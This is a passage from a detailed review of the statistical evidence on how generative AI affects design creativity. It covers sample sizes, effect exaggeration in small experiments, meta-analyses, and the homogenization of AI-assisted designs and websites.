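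*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes a similar mistake in experiments where many participants respond to a small set of pictures or other materials. It recommends mixed models like the one Fu and colleagues used for their advertisements. Such a model would not have solved the lighting experiment's problem, because it cannot estimate how much designs within a condition vary when each condition has only one design.

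Having each person make several designs makes a comparison only somewhat more precise, because one person's designs tend to resemble each other. The 277 sketches in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* came from 60 people, and the precision of the comparison depends more on the number of people than on the number of sketches.

### The smallest effect that separate groups can detect

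Most of the experiments with one session per person had enough designers to estimate this variation, but not enough to detect modest effects. Suppose each of two groups has n designers, with one score per designer. If scores are measured in standard deviations, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n). The smallest effect the experiment can detect with 80 percent power is again about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × √(2/n).

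| People per group | Smallest detectable effect | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | Avatar sketches; urban furniture |
| 21 | 0.86 | Design majors in the student poster experiment |
| 30 | 0.72 | Professionals in the second poster experiment |
| 48 | 0.57 | All students in the student poster experiment |

The group sizes for the student posters are approximate averages, and adjusting for differences between people can improve them a little. The avatar researchers used Bayesian models, which have no significance threshold, but these models do not make a sample of 20 people more informative.

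Because of the square root in the formula, halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many people. In the advertising experiment, AI raised the clients' creativity ratings by about a third of a standard deviation. Detecting a gain of that size reliably would take about 140 people in each group, with one session per person. With five people per group, as in the experiment with baby chairs and musical bricks, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of 1.8 standard deviations, and the true figure is higher because the formula underestimates it for such small groups.

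### Why significant results from small experiments tend to be too large

A small experiment can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. Suppose the true effect of AI is 0.3 standard deviations and each group has 20 people. The standard error is 0.316, so the power is only about 16 percent. To be significant, an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 0.316 = 0.62, more than twice the true effect. Over many such experiments, the significant estimates would average about 0.78.

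Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. Here it is 2.6, compared with 1.12 at 80 percent power. They say problems start when power is below 50 percent. Below 10 percent, significant results also point in the wrong direction fairly often.

Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Other influences on the sex ratio mostly shift it by about one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant estimate from that study would be about eight times too large on average, and would have the wrong sign almost one time in five.

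Exaggerated results can also make the next experiment too small. A team that trusted the estimate of 0.78 would calculate that it needed 26 people per group for 80 percent power. If the true effect were 0.3, the power would be 19 percent. Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to base their assumptions on a broader reading of the literature rather than on one promising result.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, would rather teach people about the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that could be significant. It is 0.62 in the example, and it can be calculated without guessing the true effect. In a reply published with the post, Gelman still recommends calculating likely exaggeration when planning a study, but says it rarely matters in analyses that don't select results by significance.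 Readers of a small design experiment can use either number to see that a significant estimate may be exaggerated.

### Many outcomes, small subgroups and unpublished studies

Researchers who measure many outcomes are more likely to find a significant result by luck. Vo tested three scores at three stages, or nine main tests for each group of raters. If the lights had not differed and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one significant result would have been 37 percent. Related scores tend to rise and fall together, so the true chance is somewhat lower.

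The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Vo used it when comparing pairs of lights within each test, but not across the nine tests. If it covered all nine, only the difference in sketch novelty on MTurk would remain significant. The same difference on Prolific is still believable because it repeats a specific earlier finding. The evidence for the freelancer's lead in the virtual room is much weaker, since the lead appeared in only one experiment, with a p-value of about 0.04 before any correction across tests.

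Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. With 20 designers per group and nine tests, the smallest detectable effect rises from 0.89 to 1.14 standard deviations. It is usually better to choose one or two main outcomes in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. In the exchange with Lakens, Gelman also points out that multiple comparisons are less of a concern in multilevel models, which estimate many effects together.

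Differences between subgroups are harder to detect than an overall effect. If a sample has equal numbers of novices and experts, the standard error of the difference between AI's effects on the two groups is twice that of its overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

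Hou and colleagues had an average of 21 design majors and 27 other students in each of their four groups. They could reliably detect an overall effect of 0.57 standard deviations or more, but could reliably detect a difference between the effects on the two kinds of student only if it was about 1.15 standard deviations or more. Their inconclusive evidence on who gained more novelty is therefore unsurprising. *Exploring creativity in human–AI co-creation* compared the gains of 21 students and 21 experienced designers, which was enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations of those gains or more.

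Selective publication makes exaggeration worse. Suppose 100 teams each test an image generator on two groups of 20, and the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations. About 16 teams will get a significant result. If only those 16 publish, almost all the published results will favour AI, and the average effect will be about 0.8, even if every team reports its data accurately.

### Students, short tasks and single briefs

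A larger sample gives a more precise answer, but only about the kind of people in it. A study of a thousand students designing for 20 minutes would measure AI's effect on such students precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the effect is the same for professional designers or on longer projects. Cash, Isaksson and colleagues (2022) note in *Sampling in design research* that design researchers have no common framework for discussing whom to include.

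Many of the participants in these experiments were students. *Student Participants in Empirical Studies in Engineering Design* (2021) classifies studies by features such as who takes part, how long the work lasts and whether it is part of a course. All three could change the effect of AI. Students have had less time to develop a way of working that an image generator might disrupt. Those doing a class exercise may put in less effort than designers who need to keep a client, or more if they expect a grade.

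Most of the tasks were short. Participants had 20 minutes for the avatars and 25 for each session of advertisements. The student posters took an average of 37 minutes, including about ten on ideas. A tool that speeds up rendering helps a lot when time is short, but may help less when a designer has a month. Vo's lights were an exception, because the student and the freelancer each worked for weeks on a real competition brief.

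Results from one brief may not generalize to others, just as results from one designer may not. AI might help a lot with a fantasy poster and very little with a bus timetable. If the standard deviation of its effect across briefs is 0.2 points, an experiment with a single brief estimates the average effect across briefs with a standard error of at least 0.2 points, even with thousands of designers. The avatar experiment and the advertising experiment each used only one brief.

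A larger sample also cannot correct an unfair comparison. Vo points out that in an earlier chair-design experiment with interior design students, the AI group submitted full-colour renderings while the other group submitted line sketches. If the two judges preferred colour, repeating the experiment with 500 students would give a very precise estimate that still included the effect of that preference.

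### What small experiments do well

Small samples are enough when effects are very large. In the idea stage of the poster experiments, AI raised novelty by between 1.3 and 2.0 standard deviations. Even with 20 people per group, an experiment would detect an effect of 1.3 about 98 percent of the time and would hardly exaggerate its size. The sample size is therefore no reason to dismiss those gains, whatever the doubts about how the judges saw the generated images. Testing each designer in more than one condition also lets a small study detect smaller effects, provided that carry-over between conditions does not bias the comparison.

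Small studies are also good for finding out how people work. The avatar researchers, for example, could read every prompt. One clear case is enough to show that a designer can get stuck in a certain way, but learning how common the problem is, or whether AI causes it, requires more participants.

The student's light may be most useful for suggesting an experiment. Vo noticed that the student's ten AI-assisted sketches repeated similar ideas, while the freelancer's three sketches were more varied. Many designers could produce either a few sketches by hand or many with a generator, and judges could then rate the final designs.

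### How many designers would be enough?

A convincing experiment would randomly assign designers to work with or without AI, and give both groups the same time and the same rules about other software. Everyone would submit work in the same format to judges who did not know which designs were made with AI. The researchers would publish their main outcome measures and analysis plan in advance, and report the results whatever they were.

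To choose a sample size, they first have to decide how small an effect they care about. Suppose it is 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. With the same standard deviations as before and ten raters per design, the variance of one designer's score is 0.64 + 1.44/10 = 0.784. The number of designers needed in each group is:

2 × 2.8² × 0.784 / 0.4² = 77

The study would need 110 designers per group with three raters per design, 77 with ten raters, and 64 with 120. A moderate number of raters is therefore worth having, but going from ten to 120 reduces the number of designers needed by only 13 per group.

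The next table adds other requirements one at a time, again assuming that the effect of AI varies between briefs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

| Requirement added | Designers per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a 0.4-point effect on one outcome | 77 |
| Test both novelty and usefulness, with a Bonferroni correction | 94 |
| Generalise beyond one brief, by spreading designers over eight | 133 |
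| Adjust for an earlier design that everyone makes alone (correlation 0.5) | 100 |
| Allow for 10 percent of people dropping out | 112 |

The experiment needs 224 designers in total. Adjusting for an earlier design would reduce that number, but everyone would then have to make two designs. The calculation gives 80 percent power for each outcome separately, and it is slightly optimistic because eight briefs are still not many. Comparing novices with experts would take several times as many people. The experiment may well miss a true effect smaller than 0.4 points, and Gelman and Carlin warn that researchers often plan for effects larger than the real ones.

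Cost helps explain why experiments of this size are rare. Paying 224 people the $40 that Fu and colleagues paid each participant would cost about $9,000. Paying them the $1,200 that Vo paid the freelancer would cost about $269,000, even if that fee covered both designs. Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between many people doing a short task and a few people doing a realistic one. They could run a large experiment with short tasks to estimate the effect, and a smaller one with month-long projects to check whether the effect is roughly the same size.

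An AI-only group would be much cheaper to add, and it would keep the best feature of Vo's study, which is that it compares all three ways of working. The researchers would need many separate AI designs for each brief and a fixed rule for choosing which to submit. Otherwise the AI-only results would again depend on one person's choice of one picture.

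## Pooled results for individual creativity and for diversity across people

Researchers can also overcome small samples by combining existing experiments. A meta-analysis converts each experiment's result into an effect size and takes a weighted average. In a random-effects model, researchers assume that the true effect differs between experiments and estimate the variance of those true effects, τ². Each result gets a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where v is its squared standard error. When τ² is large, a big experiment gets little more weight than a small one. I² estimates the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance.

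### Twenty-eight papers on AI and creativity

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, searched three databases up to May 2025 for papers whose titles mentioned AI and either creativity or ideas. They found 691 records, removed 96 duplicates and ruled out 516 more based on their titles and abstracts. Of the remaining 79, they rejected 34 for their study design, 15 for missing statistics and four for how they measured creativity. They then added two papers by hand, for a total of 28 papers with 8,214 participants.

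Twelve of these papers compared people with and without AI, in 21 comparisons with 2,798 participants in total. People with AI scored higher for creativity (pooled g = 0.273, 95% CI 0.018 to 0.528). Leaving out a single comparison can move the lower limit just below zero.

I² was 94 percent. τ² was 0.326, so the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.57. If they follow a normal curve, AI lowers creativity in nearly a third of settings like these. The true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −1.0 to 1.5, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

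Holzner and colleagues looked for an explanation in the kinds of people, tasks and models:

| Subgroup | Reported effect (g) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.654 | 0.237 to 1.070 |
| Academic participants | −0.057 | −0.480 to 0.367 |
| Business participants | −0.021 | −0.581 to 0.540 |
| Product ideas | 0.743 | 0.128 to 1.360 |
| Creative writing | 0.048 | −0.412 to 0.508 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.587 | 0.280 to 0.893 |
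| GPT-4 | 0.089 | −0.223 to 0.401 |

Six of the 21 comparisons come from one paper by Lee and Chung, who gave GPT-3.5, an older model, to laypeople for tasks that included product ideas. These are six of the seven comparisons involving laypeople and most of those involving GPT-3.5. The table's three large effects, for laypeople, for products and for the older model, may therefore mostly be one result appearing three times.

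Holzner and colleagues separately compared AI working alone with people working alone. The difference was g = −0.048, slightly in favour of people, with an interval from −0.257 to 0.161. AI did better than people at listing unusual uses for objects but worse at creative writing.

### Dependence and publication bias

Holzner and colleagues took one effect size from each experiment to keep the results independent. But they analysed experiments from the same paper as unrelated, even though these often share judges, tasks and a research team. The problem is worst in the comparison of AI with people, where 52 of the 100 effect sizes come from a single paper with 467 participants. Removing effect sizes one at a time showed that no single one drove the result, but this doesn't test the combined influence of those 52.

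They also tested for publication bias, which can skew the results of published small studies in one direction. They found no such skew among the 21 comparisons of people with and without AI, though the test can easily miss it when results are so few and varied. They did find a skew in the comparison of AI with people. A standard correction added 24 hypothetical missing results and moved the estimate from −0.048 to 0.364 in favour of AI. The corrected figure is no more certain than the original, because real differences between studies can produce the same skew. Still, the finding of no difference between AI and people is fragile.

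### How far the averages apply to designers

None of the 28 papers is about visual design, and every AI system in them produced text. In four papers, participants described product ideas in words, and only two of those papers compared people with and without AI. In the rest, participants wrote stories, listed uses for objects, proposed research or business ideas, or did other verbal tasks. The task closest to graphic design was writing captions for memes.

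The selection rules help explain this. Holzner and colleagues accepted only between-subjects experiments, which avoids carry-over but excludes the advertising experiment and the experiment with posters made two weeks apart. The avatar experiment used separate groups, but its title contains "design fixation" and "divergent thinking" and none of the words for creativity or ideas that the search required.

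In the advertising experiment, clients' ratings of creativity rose by about a third of a standard deviation, close to the pooled average of 0.27. But the gains in early poster ideas were several times larger, and the concepts made with ChatGPT showed no clear gain. The pooled average is most relevant to the start of a project, when a designer is putting ideas into words.

A second meta-analysis, *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, combined 44 studies and also found that people did significantly better with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 effects on tasks of every kind and found a gain of 0.53. It is therefore fairly certain that people do better with AI on average, but the size of the gain for design is uncertain.

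### How ratings can rise while diversity falls

Judges usually rate each design by itself, so an idea can earn a high score every time it appears, even though each repeat lowers diversity. Researchers often measure diversity by average pairwise distance, which means they score how different the two designs in every possible pair are and then average the scores.

The six library posters made without AI in the earlier invented example had six different central images. The six made with AI were five glowing cities and one tree. Suppose two posters with different images are 1.0 apart and two versions of the same image are 0.2 apart. Six posters make 15 pairs. Without AI, every pair is 1.0 apart, so the average is 1.0. With AI, the ten pairs of cities are 0.2 apart and the five pairs of a city and the tree are 1.0 apart:

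(10 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.0) / 15 = 0.47

The average rating rose from 4 to 5, while the average distance fell by more than half. Each designer can be right to use the generator, because nobody's poster gets worse.

Diversity falls slowly at first as more people adopt a tool. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* gives a formula for this. If a share x of people use AI, the average distance is

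(1 − x)² × D₁ + x² × D₂ + 2x(1 − x) × D₃

where D₁ is the average distance between two designs made without AI, D₂ between two made with it, and D₃ between one of each. Suppose the library figures hold for a large population, so that D₁ is 1.0, D₂ is 0.47 and D₃ is 1.0. When half the designers use AI, diversity is 0.87. When all of them do, it is 0.47. The first half of adoption costs 0.13 and the second half costs 0.40, so a survey of early adopters could make the problem look minor.

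### The pooled effect on diversity

Holzner and colleagues estimated that AI reduces diversity by g = −0.863, with an interval from −1.328 to −0.398. This effect is much larger than the gain in creativity, but the estimate comes from only six observations in four papers, with 1,017 participants. Two of the papers are about short stories, one is about research proposals and one is about business concepts.

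One of the short-story papers may not belong in the average. Its title describes a comparison of humans with language models, and Holzner and colleagues include it when comparing AI with people but not when comparing people with and without AI. It therefore seems to measure how alike the models' own stories are. Holzner and colleagues found that removing one outlying observation shrinks the effect to −0.656. They had too few studies to test for publication bias. The results vary so much that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −2.5 to 0.8.

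An effect of −0.86 means that the average diversity score was 0.86 standard deviations lower with AI, not 86 percent lower. If the scores vary little from person to person, a small absolute change produces a large effect size.

A newer analysis, De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but significant increase in similarity. It used a three-level model, which allows for several effects coming from the same study. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 19 studies, gives the effect as d = 0.334 and reports that publication bias does not explain it. This is less than half the 2025 estimate, and it is the better figure to use because it is based on 19 studies instead of four and accounts for the dependence between results.

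### Do AI-built websites look alike?

The best direct evidence from design comes from websites made by vibe coding, in which people describe what they want and an AI system builds it. Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 homepages that students had made, each for a different business. The marking scheme rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics", so the students had a reason to make their designs distinctive.

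On a scale where 100 means identical, the average pair of homepages scored 23 for visual similarity. But the median score between a homepage and its closest match in the set was 49. The two most similar sites, at 86, belonged to unrelated IT consultancies. The students' satisfaction and sense of control had no detectable relationship with how unusual their sites were. That makes sense, because a student who never sees the other 72 sites can't tell whether theirs is typical.

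Boussioux and colleagues calculated that the 73 homepages amounted to about 12 distinct designs and the businesses to about 22 distinct types. They take this as a sign that the designs were much less varied than the briefs. But the first number comes from graded similarity scores and the second from sorting businesses into categories, so the two are not on the same scale. AI also may not be the only cause of the similarity. Boussioux and colleagues cite an analysis of sites from 2003 to 2019, which found that websites were already becoming more alike after 2007.

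*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains how such convergence could happen. The researchers reviewed 63 articles, posts and papers and tried six website-building tools, but did not measure how similar any websites were. In their account, a short request leaves most choices about layout, colour and type to the model, which uses common defaults. A beginner then accepts the first plausible result because changing it is difficult. In one example, the models produced a sparse, minimalist page for a Japanese retailer and described this style as a cultural preference, although Japanese websites are often dense with information. The explanation is reasonable, but it still needs to be tested by comparing websites built this way with ones built in other ways.

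### Personas and other remedies

In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue that separate AI sessions produce similar ideas because they draw on the same training data, and because later training pushes models further towards typical answers. One remedy is to ask the model to respond as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps. Another is to show designers AI-made variants of a successful design instead of the original, so that they learn what makes it work without copying its surface details.

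*FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested personas on images of logos, packaging, interiors, food and app screens. Each simulated person had a background and a set of tastes, and criticised and revised its own image. The images were more varied with personas, with an average pairwise distance of 0.19, compared with 0.12 with a generic assistant. The increase was largest for interiors, from 0.05 to 0.14. Twenty people who compared grids of the images also tended to find the persona grids more varied.

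The average distance was even higher, at 0.26, when Choi and colleagues asked real people an open question about their preferences and had the same system turn the answers into images. The persona prompts were much longer than the generic one, so some of their gain may have come from the extra length. Nobody judged whether the more varied images were better designs, and a random collection of pictures would score very high on distance.

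*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* combined personas with five language models. For stories and scientific hypotheses, this mixture kept diversity higher than a single model did in most settings. Diversity sometimes peaked when only some people used AI. Under the formula, this can happen when designs made with AI and designs made without it are equally varied, but differ more between the two groups than within them. For example, if D₁ and D₂ are both 0.9 and D₃ is 1.0, a population in which half the people use AI scores 0.95.

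Researchers disagree about which part of the work people should keep to preserve diversity. Boussioux and colleagues cite a synthesis in which AI narrowed diversity when it supplied ideas, but largely didn't when it refined people's own. In the stories and hypotheses, however, diversity was higher when AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text than when the roles were reversed. The measure may explain the conflict, because a program that compares texts responds to wording as well as ideas, so whoever writes the final version strongly affects the score. In design, a shared rendering style could similarly make two different ideas look alike.

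Shin and colleagues propose making the tools less smooth to use. For example, if someone asks for a website for a café in São Paulo, the tool could show contrasting styles and ask which suits the place before producing a finished page. The researchers have not yet tested whether this makes websites more varied.

### Does the person add anything?

In the 171 effects for which Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI-only comparison, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone or the AI alone, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Many of those tasks have nothing to do with creativity. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, notes that the team's earlier meta-analysis found significantly greater gains for creating content than for making decisions. This difference between kinds of task doesn't by itself establish that a designer improves on what the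 AI would have made alone.

*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, from August 2026, compared AI pairs, a single AI and pairs of people. They wrote 50 to 100 words on each of three tasks: improving a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive office parties and finding ways for society to save water. In one kind of AI pair, one copy of GPT-4 proposed an idea and another criticised it until it earned ten out of ten, which took about four rounds. In the other, the two copies took turns criticising and revising.

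In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, trained judges rated both kinds of AI pair above the human pairs for creativity and novelty on all three tasks. The AI pairs also beat the single AI for novelty on every task, but the single AI had only one attempt, so the study can't separate the benefit of a second AI from the benefit of revising. It also didn't include people working alone or people working with AI, so it can't show what a person contributes to a joint effort. Human pairs are a weak baseline too, because people in groups often hold back ideas or wait for their turn to speak.

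The pilot that Hemmatian and colleagues published in July 2026 did pair people with AI. The researchers report that the 62 students' ideas were statistically equivalent in originality whether they worked with a human partner or with GPT-4. Their test rules out a gap of more than about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but a smaller gap could still matter. The students also took a test alone, but it lasted two minutes and the chats lasted four, so the pilot has no matched condition for working alone. GPT-4 did not do the full task by itself either.

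Both studies used tasks that required people to come up with ideas but not to draw, build or finish anything. These tasks leave out some of what a designer contributes, such as rejecting bad images, fixing lettering and understanding the client.

People may contribute more to diversity than to average quality. In the experiment on stories and hypotheses, copying the AI's answer unchanged gave the highest quality and the lowest diversity, while involving a person preserved more diversity. Having more people may also help. *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono, 2025) found that groups with AI brainstormed more original and flexible ideas than individuals with AI. But adding AI to a group reduced the number of ideas its members came up with, without significantly changing the quality.

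### Do results from older models still apply?

Most of this evidence is about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the design experiments used image generators such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney V4 and early versions of Stable Diffusion. The language and image models of late 2026 are far more capable, so old estimates of how much AI improves a design are the findings least likely to still hold.

The pooled studies can't show how those estimates should change for newer models. Holzner and colleagues found that GPT-4 working alone did better against people than other models did. But *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies published up to January 2025, found no significant difference between people and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Neither analysis includes a model from 2026. A stronger model could improve joint work while leaving the person less to add.

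In design, some things that AI tools used to do badly are now basic requirements. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had professional creatives rate advertisements, brand images, videos and web pages from newer models, such as GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3. The raters agreed most on checkable faults such as illegible text. Once a design was technically sound, their preferences depended more on taste. The benchmark has no designs made by people without AI, so it can't show whether clearer lettering would now make AI-supported advertisements more useful than those made without AI.

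Diversity still falls with better models. The stories and hypotheses came from models of 2025 and 2026, and they became less diverse as more people used the same model. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared three years of models from different companies. The average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses task, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on a broader set of open-ended questions. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that different companies' models gave similar ideas, mostly about digital technology, even with prompts meant to make them more creative. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than it once did.

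Researchers dispute how alike language models are. A 2025 paper argued that they are converging on an "Artificial Hivemind", using metaphors for time as its main example. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the test with newer models and 12 topics, and found that time was among the least varied topics. It also notes that the original paper never measured how similar people's answers would be. This weakens claims that AI is less diverse than people, but it doesn't affect the finding that models have grown more alike over time.

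There is less evidence about generations of image models. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) generated pictures of people in various occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. The share who appeared white rose slightly, from 57 percent in version 1.5 to 62 percent in version 3 Medium. This result is about who appears in a picture rather than how varied the designs are, and version 3 Medium is an old model. To find out whether newer generators make designers' work more or less alike, researchers would have to give the same brief to groups using different generations and to a group using no generator.
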